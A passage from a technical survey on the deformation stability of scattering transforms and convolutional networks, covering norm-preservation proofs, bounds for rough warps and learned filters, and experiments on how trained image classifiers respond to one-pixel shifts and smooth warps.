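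The equations have a unique solution only if the slopes point in at least two directions. Near a long straight edge, all features vary only across the edge, so movement along it does not change them. Inside a uniform grating, the features hardly vary, so the equations contain no information about the displacement.

### Does the transform preserve the norm?

A constant feature map is also stable to deformations, so it matters how much of the image survives. Since W preserves the norm and the modulus does not change it, each layer divides its input exactly between the averages it outputs and the modulus images it passes on. After N layers,

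‖x‖² = (squared norm of all coefficients of orders 0 to N − 1) + ‖U_N x‖².

The full transform therefore preserves the norm, ‖Sx‖ = ‖x‖, exactly when the remainder ‖U_N x‖ goes to zero. We expect the remainder to go to zero because each modulus moves energy to lower frequencies until the averaging window captures it. *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* (2016) explains that the number of steps this takes should be proportional to the number of octaves (halvings of the frequency) between the wave and the window.

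Mallat's 2012 proof needed an extra condition on the wavelet, which he called *admissibility*. It requires a certain sum over all scales and directions to stay positive, so that the average frequency keeps falling from layer to layer. He checked it numerically for one wavelet in one dimension. Chua and colleagues knew of no wavelet in two or more dimensions that anyone had shown to satisfy it, so for a decade the theorem had no confirmed example for images. The stability bound for a fixed number of layers is unaffected, because its proof does not use admissibility.

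Getter (2026), in *Universal admissibility for scattering transforms*, removed the condition. The filters only have to be integrable and preserve the norm, and the averaging filter has to respond to constant images. The proof is short and relies on the fact that a modulus is never negative. Take all the modulus images after N layers and measure their overlap with copies of themselves shifted by a small vector v. Expanding the square gives

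2‖U_N x‖² = (squared distance between U_N x and its shifted copy) + 2 (overlap).

No layer increases distances, so the distance term is at most ‖L_v x − x‖², which is small when v is small. The overlap is nonnegative, and its average over small shifts is at most a constant times the energy that the averaging filter extracts at layer N. The energies extracted at all layers add up to at most ‖x‖², so the energy extracted at layer N goes to zero as N grows, and so does the average overlap. Therefore ‖U_N x‖² also goes to zero.

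The remainder can shrink slowly. For an image whose slopes have a finite L2 norm, Getter proves that ‖U_N x‖ decreases at least as fast as 1/√N. Images with sharp edges are rougher, and the guaranteed rate for them is slower than N^(−1/4). *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives exponential rates for sufficiently regular signals and certain filters, but no such rate holds in general. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) proves that the decay can be arbitrarily slow, and Getter constructs a set of very smooth filters and a very smooth one-dimensional signal for which it is slower than any exponential.

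These rates matter because, when the number of layers is unlimited, the stability theorem requires ‖U₀x‖ + ‖U₁x‖ + … to be finite. An infinite sum of terms of size 1/√N is infinite, so Getter's general result proves norm preservation but does not extend the stability bound to infinitely many layers. That would require faster decay for the particular images and filters. In practice, the transform stops after two or three orders, and the bound with the factor m applies.

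Preserving the norm is also weaker than separating images. It guarantees that only the zero image has zero features, but it does not ensure that different images have features that are far apart. For instance, an image x and its negative −x have the same norm and identical coefficients of every order except zero. If the image contains only fine detail, its order-zero coefficients are close to zero, so x and −x have nearly the same features.

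### How far a stretch must move the features

Norm preservation also sets a limit on stability. Stretching a two-dimensional image x to x((1 − s)u) multiplies its norm by 1/(1 − s), because each detail covers a larger area. If S preserves the norm, the norm of the features grows by the same factor, and so

‖S(L_τ x) − Sx‖ ≥ ‖x‖/(1 − s) − ‖x‖ ≥ s‖x‖.

A 5% stretch therefore moves the features by at least 5.3% of the image's norm. Mallat combines a slightly weaker form of this inequality with the upper bound to conclude that a stretch moves the features by an amount of order s‖x‖. No choice of wavelets could reduce this to order s².

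The argument applies to any feature map that preserves the norm, not just to scattering. It depends entirely on the stretched picture having a larger area. Dividing the features by their norm would remove this particular lower bound, and a classifier that compares only the directions of feature vectors would be unaffected by the change in length.

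## How far the guarantee reaches: rough deformations, other networks and learned filters

Mallat's stability theorem covers warps with bounded second derivatives and networks whose filters are fixed wavelets. Many warps are rougher than that, and most image networks learn their filters from data. Later work relaxed both assumptions, but its bounds are usually weaker or hold for a smaller class of images.

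### Warps with fewer derivatives

For an exponent α between 0 and 1, the *Hölder size* of a displacement field is the smallest number H for which

|τ(u) − τ(v)| ≤ H |u − v|^α

holds for every pair of points. With α = 1, H would be the largest gradient. A smaller α lets the field change more abruptly over short distances. A field belongs to the class C^(1+α) if it has a bounded gradient and that gradient has a finite Hölder size.

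Nicola and Trapasso proved that the scattering transform is stable for deformation fields in C^(1+α), for any α > 0. They also showed that the Hölder size of the field itself, with exponent α below 1, does not bound the change in the features.

Their counterexample is one-dimensional. Take a signal that rises steadily by an amount a per pixel over a stretch of 64 pixels, and a displacement field that ripples within that stretch with a period of 8 pixels and an amplitude of half a pixel. Its largest gradient is about 0.4. On the ramp,

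x(u − τ(u)) = x(u) − a τ(u),

so the warp adds a fine ripple to the signal. If the ripple is fine enough compared with the ramp, different wavelets respond to the two. The ripple then produces scattering coefficients of its own, and because the transform preserves the norm, the features change by roughly the norm of the ripple.

If we shrink the signal and the field together by a factor of 2, and raise the contrast to keep the signal's norm the same, the largest displacement and the period of the ripple both halve, so the gradient remains 0.4. The features of the shrunken pair are shrunken copies of the features that the original pair would have with a window twice as wide. Nicola and Trapasso's lower bound for the original pair holds for every window width, so the features move by at least the same fixed amount after any number of halvings. After ten halvings, the largest displacement has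 fallen to 1/1024 of its original value, and the Hölder size for α = 1/2 has fallen to 1/32 of its original value.

This is consistent with the Lipschitz condition, because the deformation size includes the gradient. It shows that the gradient term is necessary even with a very wide averaging window. Every field in the sequence is infinitely smooth, so the problem comes from how the fields are measured, not from roughness in any one of them. On a pixel grid, the sequence has to stop after two halvings, when the ripple's period reaches 2 pixels.

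The positive result keeps the first two terms of Mallat's K(τ) and replaces the second derivatives with the Hölder size of the gradient. Suppose the horizontal displacement near a vertical line is proportional to |u₁|^(3/2), where u₁ is the distance from the line. The second derivative is infinite on the line, so Mallat's theorem does not apply. The newer theorem applies because the gradient behaves like |u₁|^(1/2), which has a finite Hölder size for α = 1/2.

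A displacement of 0.1|u₁| is rougher still. Its gradient jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 at the line u₁ = 0, which creases the warp. Software that interpolates displacements linearly over a mesh of triangles produces such creases. The 2022 paper does not settle this borderline case, or that of fields whose gradient is merely continuous. For images whose frequencies do not exceed some limit R, it does give a bound that needs no derivatives beyond the gradient, under an assumption on the filters that it verifies in one dimension. The gradient term in this bound has an extra factor of (1 + 2^J R)^ε. With a 16-pixel window and the highest frequency of a pixel grid, R = π, this factor is only 1.5 for ε = 0.1, but the bound also has a constant that depends on ε, and the theorem does not give its value.

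### Stability inherited from the image

All of these results rely on wavelets. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, allow almost any filters, including learned ones, and almost any non-linearity. They require only that no layer increase the distance between inputs. Dividing each layer's filters by a suitable constant ensures this, although a linear classifier can undo the division with larger weights.

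Their proof has two steps. The whole network does not increase distances either, so

‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖L_τ x − x‖.

It remains to bound how far the warp moves the image itself. If x contains no frequencies above R, its slope has a norm of at most a constant times R‖x‖, and moving each point by up to ‖τ‖∞ changes the image by at most

‖L_τ x − x‖ ≤ C R ‖τ‖∞ ‖x‖,

provided that the entries of the Jacobian are small (at most 1/4 for images). The features obey the same bound, with a constant C that does not depend on the network.

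The strength of this guarantee depends on how fine the detail in the image is. If the image contains only waves with periods of at least 32 pixels, a shift changes it by at most 0.2‖x‖ per pixel. If it contains periods down to 2 pixels, the limit is the earlier π‖x‖ per pixel. That limit is uninformative for shifts above 0.64 pixels, because it exceeds the largest possible distance, 2‖x‖.

Sharp edges contain arbitrarily high frequencies, so the bound does not apply to them at all. Grohs, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions*, therefore treat a different class of images. A *cartoon function* consists of two smooth parts separated by a smooth closed curve, like a plain object on a plain background. A warp changes each smooth part in proportion to ‖τ‖∞. It can also move the edge between them, which changes the image in proportion to the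 square root of the displacement, as in the earlier example of a shifted edge. The total is

‖L_τ x − x‖ ≤ C_K ‖τ‖∞^(1/2),

where K limits the contrast, the slopes and the length of the curve. The same example shows that the exponent 1/2 cannot be improved.

This bound is weaker than a Lipschitz condition, so it does not imply that the features are differentiable or that small deformations act on them almost linearly.

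Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues (2016), in *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction*, prove a version for rows of N pixels that also covers max pooling. If τ is measured in row widths, the features change by at most 4K(N‖τ‖∞)^(1/2). For a one-pixel shift, this bound is 4K for any row length. For example, K = 1 for a row of 256 pixels that is black except for a white block of 128 pixels in the middle. A one-pixel shift alters one pixel at each end of the block, which changes the row by 1.4 in norm. The bound on the change in the features is 4, which is less than three times the change in the row, and the row itself has a norm of 11.

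Such estimates are easy to apply, but they do not explain why a network would be better than raw pixels. Grohs and colleagues point out that their bound holds for every map that does not increase distances, including the identity map. In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal make the same criticism of Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound, saying that it only shows the features to be as sensitive to deformations as the original signal.

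Ramakrishnan and Varrier (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform*, extend the approach to a family of transforms from optics that includes the ordinary Fourier transform. Their convolution amounts to multiplying the image by a *chirp*, a wave whose frequency rises steadily with position, then convolving as usual and removing the chirp. They prove that the features are insensitive to deformations for cartoon functions and for a modified class of band-limited functions.

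With suitable pooling, their features also become nearly invariant to a modified shift that multiplies the image by a position-dependent phase. For most parameter values, this operation does not simply shift an ordinary photograph, so the result matters more for optical signals than for object recognition. A model using the transform classified MNIST digits more accurately than a fully connected network, but this is a fairly weak comparison because a fully connected network has no built-in equivariance to shifts.

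### Where the structure of the network matters

Nicola and Trapasso distinguish stability *inherited* from a class of images from *structural* stability, which comes from the design of the feature map. The difference is largest for fine detail. In the earlier example, a 5% stretch changed a patch of stripes with a period of 4 pixels by 0.96 of its norm. An inherited bound cannot be smaller than this, because it bounds the change in the image itself. But because of the wavelets and the modulus, the pair of first-order scattering coefficients given earlier changes by only about 6% of its length between gratings with periods of 4 and 4.2 pixels, which differ by the same 5%.

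Wiatowski and Bölcskei do have an argument in favour of their approach. Mallat's bound for an unlimited number of layers applies only to images with a finite mixed scattering norm, and they consider this difficult to establish analytically. For one-dimensional signals and suitable wavelets, Nicola and Trapasso later found a simple test: the norm is finite if

∫ |x̂(ω)|² log^β(e + 2^J|ω|) dω

is finite for some β above 2. A signal with a few jumps passes. Its squared Fourier coefficients fall off like 1/ω², fast enough for the integral to converge despite the logarithm. Mallat's bound, which is proportional to K(τ), therefore covers one-dimensional signals with edges, for which the inherited bound shrinks only as a square root.

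For pure shifts, Wiatowski and Bölcskei also prove that if layer k pools by a factor S_k, shifting the input by c shifts the features at layer n by c/(S₁S₂⋯Sₙ). After five layers that each pool by a factor of 2, a 16-pixel shift has shrunk to half a pixel. The features of that layer then hardly change if the filter that produces the output is smooth enough. Without pooling, the features remain fully equivariant at any depth.

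But this theorem treats images as functions on the continuous plane, where pooling shrinks the feature image without discarding any of its values. Subsampling on a pixel grid does discard values, so the theorem describes real networks well only if they blur enough before subsampling to prevent aliasing.

### Jumps, folds and random jitter

Structural stability is also limited to warps with a small gradient. For example, an image might have black and white stripes, each 4 pixels wide, and the displacement field might equal 4 pixels on the black stripes and zero on the white ones. Every black pixel would take its value from the neighboring white stripe, turning the whole image white. No point would move by more than the width of a stripe, but all the fine detail would disappear, and the image's scattering transform would change a lot.

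Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, bound the effect of such fields without assuming any smoothness. Displacements may jump, fold the picture or vary independently from pixel to pixel. The image, however, must have a limited resolution s, which means that it is a sum of smooth bumps of width about s, spaced s apart. For images in the plane, every feature map with Lipschitz constant Lip(Φ) then satisfies

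‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C Lip(Φ) (‖τ‖∞/s) ‖x‖.

The bound here depends on the displacement relative to the finest detail in the image. Mallat's displacement term instead divides the displacement by the width of the averaging window, which is usually much larger. With a resolution of 2 pixels and a window of 16 pixels, a 1-pixel displacement counts as 1/2 here and as 1/16 in Mallat's term.

Wavelets do not improve on this, although they do help with smooth warps. The 2021 paper shows that the dependence on ‖τ‖∞/s is already the best possible for scattering networks. When displacements are much larger than s, a field can increase the norm of an image. For example, setting τ(u) = u within 5 pixels of the origin makes every point of that disk copy the value at the origin. A bright dot at the origin with a radius of 1 pixel then becomes a disk with a radius of 5 pixels and about five times the norm.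 The output of a feature map that preserves the norm must therefore change by at least four times the norm of the original image.

These are worst cases, and random displacements can be treated more gently. If the length of the displacement has the same probability distribution at every point, the mean squared change in the features of an image is at most

C Lip(Φ)² E[|τ|²]

times the square of a measure of the image's roughness. The displacements may follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper limit, so ‖τ‖∞ can be infinite. Halving the typical jitter halves the typical change. The roughness is finite only for continuous images, though, which excludes ideal sharp edges.

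### Learned filters

A bound for learned networks must account for features that depend on the training data. Bietti and Mairal avoid this by constructing a fixed representation Φ rich enough that many trained networks are linear functions of it. The learned filters then become part of the linear predictor, and they can analyse the stability of Φ without any data.

Each layer of Φ performs three operations. At every position, it first collects the surrounding *patch*, a small block of values from the previous layer. It then maps each patch to a long, possibly infinite vector. The inner product of two such vectors is given by a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two patches, such as

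‖z‖ ‖z′‖ exp(cos θ − 1),

where θ is the angle between patches z and z′. This step preserves norms and does not increase distances. Finally, the layer blurs the result with a Gaussian of width σ_k, which grows from layer to layer.

For n layers and warps with ‖∇τ‖∞ up to 1/2, the result is

‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖∞) ‖x‖.

The width of the last pooling window, σₙ, replaces 2^J. As in Mallat's proof, most of the argument shows that each layer nearly commutes with the warp. The kernel step acts separately on each patch and commutes exactly, so only patch extraction and blurring contribute errors.

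Patch size matters because a deformation τ can move a value at offset c from the patch's centre by up to ‖∇τ‖∞|c| relative to the centre, and this bound is largest at the patch's edge. If the previous layer has blurred the image over a width σ, the effect depends on ‖∇τ‖∞|c|/σ. Bietti and Mairal therefore assume that patches reach no further than κ times the width of the previous blur. For images, their C₁ grows like κ³.

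Small patches require more layers to reach the same final window, but they still make κ³(1 + n) smaller. Suppose that each layer widens the blur by a factor equal to κ and that the last blur should be 64 times the first. With κ = 2 this takes six layers, and κ³(1 + n) is 56. With κ = 4 it takes three layers and gives 256, and with κ = 8 it takes two and gives 1,536. By this measure, deep networks with small filters are better, such as the 3 × 3 filters in many convolutional networks.

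Large patches can also allow filters that are themselves unstable. A first-layer filter that contains many periods of a fine wave is about as sensitive to stretching as a single Fourier coefficient. A 3 × 3 filter on the pixel grid is too small to contain that many periods.

The bound depends only weakly on the finest detail. The representation starts with a slight blur of width σ₀, and if κ = 2, halving this width while keeping the final window fixed adds about one layer. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound, by contrast, doubles when the highest frequency doubles. Mallat's bound for wavelets needs no initial blur.

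Bietti and Mairal checked these predictions on handwritten digits with a two-layer version of Φ, comparing a picture of a 5 with deformed copies and with other digits. The distance in feature space grew almost in proportion to the size of the deformation. Larger patches increased this distance, and wider pooling in the last layer reduced the additional effect of shifts. Other 5s were further from the original than slightly deformed copies were, and digits with other labels were further still on average.

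The representation also retains all the information in the image, as long as each layer subsamples by no more than the width of its patches. But recovering the image requires undoing the blur, which can greatly amplify small errors, so retaining the information does not guarantee the margin between classes that a stable classifier needs.

### From features to scores

If a network's score is a linear function of the features, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

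|f(L_τ x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖.

The norm of the predictor w thus limits how much the score can change when a warp moves the features. If a warp moves the features by 0.05 and ‖w‖ = 10, the score moves by at most 0.5. But if a small warp turns a 4 into a 9 and moves the features by only 0.1, a predictor that scores the two at +1 and −1 needs a norm of at least 20. Tasks in which slight deformations change the label therefore require a less stable predictor.

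Bietti and Mairal show that the linear functions of Φ include convolutional networks with certain smooth activation functions, and they bound the norm of the corresponding w using the network's weights. This norm also appears in generalization bounds, so a network that fits its training set with a small norm has guarantees for both its stability to deformations and its performance on new data. Ordinary training does not control the norm directly. It is easier to control in *convolutional kernel networks*, which approximate Φ with finitely many features and learn a linear predictor on top, because controlling the norm of the last layer is usually enough.

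The *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It is the most common activation function in such networks, but its kink at zero keeps it out of this space of functions. For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal instead prove a bound directly on the score:

|f(L_τ x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ (‖W₁‖‖W₂‖⋯‖Wₙ‖) (C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖∞) ‖x‖.

Here w contains the weights of the last, linear layer, and ‖W_k‖ is the *spectral norm* of layer k, the largest factor by which its filters can lengthen a patch. The product appears because each layer can amplify the differences from earlier layers.

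The product can greatly overestimate this amplification, because each factor describes the worst input for its own layer, and there may be no image that is the worst input for every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two features and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But together they return any non-negative input unchanged, and the ReLU between them has no effect. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, but the network still returns its input.

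Other researchers have criticised generalisation bounds based on spectral norms as too pessimistic, and Bietti and Mairal acknowledge that their bound on the norm of w may have similar drawbacks. They suggest penalising such norms during training, which would make the guarantees more informative. The theorem also assumes an architecture unlike most real networks, with a Gaussian blur at every layer and no max pooling. The bound is therefore better evidence about which designs favour stability than about how much a particular trained network's output will change when an image is deformed.

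### Pooling over affine transformations

King and colleagues keep learned filters and a form of max pooling but restrict the deformations to affine ones, such as shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. The first layer of their *transversal pooling* network computes the overlap ⟨x, g.ψ⟩ between the image and every transformed copy of a learned template ψ. The next layer divides the transformations into ranges and keeps the largest overlap in each.

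Ordinary max pooling does this for shifts, where each range is a square block of positions. For rotations, one could use twelve ranges of 30° each. If a picture of a 6 turns by a few degrees, most of the best matches stay within their ranges. A half-turn moves them to the opposite side of the circle, so the network can still tell a 6 from a 9. King and colleagues also use their networks to predict whether tropical cyclones will intensify rapidly, where a storm's orientation is informative because the storm is moving.

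Their September 2026 paper proves explicit bounds on how much a single pooled coefficient changes under an affine transformation of the image. A short calculation shows why such bounds are possible. King and colleagues scale intensities so that affine transformations preserve inner products, and therefore

|⟨g.x, ψ⟩ − ⟨x, ψ⟩| = |⟨x, g⁻¹.ψ − ψ⟩| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖g⁻¹.ψ − ψ‖.

The last factor depends only on the template. If the template is smooth, a small transformation barely changes it, however fine the detail in the image. Taking a maximum also keeps the change small, because if each overlap in a range changes by at most δ, their maximum does too.

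Bounding all the coefficients together is harder. A narrow template changes more than a wide one under the same shift, so the individual bounds get worse at finer scales, and adding them up would give a poor overall bound. Mallat needed the structure of wavelets to control this sum. An affine transformation of the plane also has only six parameters for the whole image, whereas a general warp can have a different set of six near every point. A small template covers only one neighbourhood, where a smooth warp is almost affine, but a proof based on this would need to limit how quickly the gradient varies, as the bounds for C^(1+α) fields do.

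## What trained networks do under shifts and deformations

The bounds for learned networks depend on the weights, so we can't tell from them whether training produces stable features. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by shifting or warping images and recording how much a trained network's output changes.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs before and after one-pixel shifts that people cannot see. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph and resized it for the network, then repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. The top class changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs in VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three widely used convolutional networks. In another test, they shrank each photograph to about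 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The top class then changed for 11% to 29% of the photographs.

Subsampling is one cause of this sensitivity to small shifts, because it preserves exact equivariance only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss put this factor at 60 for one network, so only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts is a multiple of it both horizontally and vertically. When they attached classifiers to intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers from early layers, and the share grew with depth.

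The training data are another cause of this sensitivity to shifts. The networks had trained on random crops, so they had seen many shifted copies of each photograph. But photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and a network can fit such a training set by becoming invariant only for pictures of that kind. Azulay and Weiss used a network's features to measure how similar each test photograph was to its ten nearest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the photographs most similar to the training data, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones.

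The Lipschitz condition requires a single constant for all images, but these networks behave as if they had a small constant for typical photographs and a much larger one for other images.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied the standard remedy for aliasing to max pooling, which takes the largest value in a small window at every position and then keeps only every second result. Zhang's *BlurPool* adds a blur between these two steps. For the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are about a third as far apart in Euclidean distance.

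Zhang retrained ResNet50 with BlurPool and tested it on pairs of randomly shifted crops of the same photograph. The network assigned both crops the same class 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% without BlurPool. Doubling the number of layers instead raised this consistency by only 0.6 points. BlurPool also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards detail. The benefit was not limited to shifts. In short clips of a slowly rotating or growing picture, the network with BlurPool changed its predicted class about 17% less often between frames.

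Greater stability sometimes came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with shifted copies in the training set, the strongest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang made the blur filters trainable, accuracy held but consistency fell by about a percentage point. Ordinary training does not directly optimize for this stability.

Blurring cannot guarantee invariance, because a later ReLU can make the output depend on position again. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single bright pixel, blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then subsampled. Depending on the pixel's position, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so their average is invariant, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 responds only to the second row. In their tests of Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift of a small picture on a black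 background still changed about 15% of the answers. A network without any subsampling was exactly invariant on CIFAR-10, but such a network would take too much computation for large images.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoids the blur by choosing the subsampling grid from the data. Each layer keeps the grid with the largest norm, rather than always the one that starts with the first value. If the image shifts by one pixel, the large values move to a different grid, and the layer selects that grid instead. This makes the network exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts.

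### Realistic shifts and larger models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, which brings new scenery into the picture rather than wrapping the old scenery around to the other side. They cut a 224 × 224 pixel window out of a 256 × 256 photograph and moved the window by one pixel. They then checked whether the shift changed the predicted class, and whether it changed which of 1,300 photographs of the same class had features most similar to those of the test image.

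The table gives the percentage of photographs whose result stayed the same under a random one-pixel shift and under the worst one-pixel shift. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP was trained on images paired with text. AFC is a convolutional network designed for exact invariance to wrap-around shifts.

| Model | Accuracy | Same class, random shift | Same class, worst shift | Same nearest image, random shift | Same nearest image, worst shift |
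|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 95.1 |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can change the representation significantly for about 40% of images. That figure comes from the nearest-image test with the worst shift, which is very sensitive because when two photographs are almost equally similar to the test image, a tiny change in the features is enough to switch which one is nearest. The predicted classes were much more stable. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's predicted class for only 2.4% of the photographs, less than half the rate for ResNet50.

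The last row shows their remedy, which needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. This is a form of registration, so it has the jumps described earlier, for instance when that crop moves out of the frame. The remedy lowers DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 points.

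Two papers extend these results to multimodal models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, often changed their answer to a question about a picture when the picture was shifted by a few pixels or the question was harmlessly reworded. The stability of small open models' answers to a question also helped predict whether the large models would answer it correctly. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests multimodal models on rotated and rescaled pictures, from sparse sketches to photographs, and calls their visual invariance fragile.

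The features of DINOv2 look more stable in *What DINO saw* (2026). The paper transforms an image, computes the features of each patch, moves them back to their original places and uses a linear classifier to assign a class to every part of the picture. The overlap with the correct answer was 0.762 for untransformed images and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but it fell to 0.476 when the picture was turned upside down and to 0.456 after a quarter-turn. So the features are nearly equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, as one might expect from training on mostly upright photographs. However, the overlap score averages over whole regions, which hides the small movements that the nearest-image test detects.

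### The Lie derivative of 410 networks

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained image classifiers to find out what makes a network equivariant. They used the *Lie derivative*, which measures how fast equivariance fails as a transformation begins. For translations, it is computed by shifting the image by t, applying the network, shifting the output back and taking the derivative with respect to t at t = 0. The result is zero for an equivariant network. Class scores have no position, so they are not shifted back, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which they change when the image starts to move. The *local equivariance error* is the square of this rate, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs.

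More accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors, whatever their architecture. Vision transformers were often more equivariant to translation than convolutional networks, although nothing in their design favours equivariance to one-pixel shifts. But when Gruver and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in equivariance between the two kinds. The same held for rotations and shears.

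The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the total error can be split into contributions from each layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and non-linearities. In transformers, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches, and the non-linear layers shared the rest about equally. Aliasing in the non-linearities affects both kinds of network, which helps explain why convolution gives less of an advantage than expected from its design.

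BlurPool reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods had a greater effect. One of these methods is to train on blends of two photographs, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

All kinds of network were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less so on medical images. The gap was about the same for transformers and convolutional networks. The drop in equivariance fits the earlier finding that a network's invariance depends on how typical the image is.

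Architecture still matters if a network ends in dense layers. In the VGG-16 experiment described earlier, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that shifts of up to 50 pixels reduced accuracy by an average of 9% in the original network but only 5% in the version that averages over positions.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) suggests how a transformer can learn invariance to translation, based on a small experiment with two-block transformers trained on shifted copies of three-dimensional shapes. The first block subtracts from the features a term that changes under translation in nearly the same way they do, much like subtracting an object's centre of mass from its coordinates. The attention in the second block then hardly depends on the object's position.

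### Why a shifted crop is a poor test of deformations

In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) object to the earlier experiments because Mallat's condition concerns warps, and shifting a crop isn't a warp. Shifting a crop removes content on one side and adds new content on the other, which no diffeomorphism can do. A small picture on a black background has a different problem, because it looks unlike anything in the training set.

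The objection applies to a crop that moves by one pixel, but the effect is small. The new column makes up 1/224 of the picture. If the error there is as large as the intensities, its norm is about 0.07‖x‖. In the bound for a warped image plus noise, this error adds about as much as the shift, whose size is 0.06 for 2^J = 16. Both terms are small, so a large change in the output still violates the bound for moderate C.

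Zhang's CIFAR-10 tests also used wrap-around shifts, which discard no pixels. A network trained without shifted copies still classified two random shifts of the same picture differently 12% of the time, so aliasing is a genuine failure of stability. But these rates don't measure how networks respond to smooth warps that leave the frame in place.

### Pooling and smooth filters

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues had already tested smooth warps in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018). They placed a 5 × 5 grid of control points on ImageNet photographs, moved each point by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and interpolated smoothly between the points. They then measured the distance between the features of the original and warped images, and divided it by the typical distance between the features of two different images.

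Before training, networks with pooling layers were more stable under warps than networks without them, as the designers of such layers had intended. After training, the two kinds of network had almost the same sensitivity to warps at each layer. Training had made the networks with pooling more sensitive, so their initial stability was evidently greater than the task required.

The trained networks all had smooth filters. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar acts like a coarser filter combined with a local average, so it can replace a pooling layer. To test this, Ruderman and colleagues blurred the random filters of an untrained network, which made it more stable. They also created artificial tasks in which each class consisted of warped copies of one digit, and networks trained on stronger warps learned smoother filters.

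Networks of different designs no longer reached the same pattern of stability when trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. A network's stability therefore depends on the labels as well as the images, which supports Mallat's view that stability reflects a symmetry of the labelling function.

### Random deformations and relative stability

Petrini and colleagues constructed random warps with a controlled amount of stretching. They fixed the average of ∫ |∇τ(u)|² du and chose the most random distribution of displacement fields with that average, called the *maximum-entropy* distribution. Each component of τ is then a sum of waves,

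τ₁(u) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu₁) sin(jπu₂),

with positions measured in image widths. The coefficients Cᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), where T sets the strength of the warp. The sum contains only waves with i² + j² ≤ c². With these variances, every wave contributes equally to the average stretching. The displacement is zero at the edge of the frame, so no content enters or leaves.

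The main experiments use c = 3 and a typical displacement of one pixel. With c = 3, only four waves contribute to each component of the displacement. On a 32 × 32 picture, the typical gradient of the displacement is roughly 0.2. Much smaller displacements would make the results depend on how the software interpolates between pixels, and much larger ones could fold the picture.

The *relative stability* compares the effect of these warps with that of noise:

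R_f = median ‖f(L_τ x) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Here f is the network's output, and η is random noise whose norm equals the average pixel distance between an image and its warped copy. If R_f = 1, the network is as sensitive to warps as to noise of the same size. If R_f = 0.01, a warp typically moves the output a tenth as far as the noise does.

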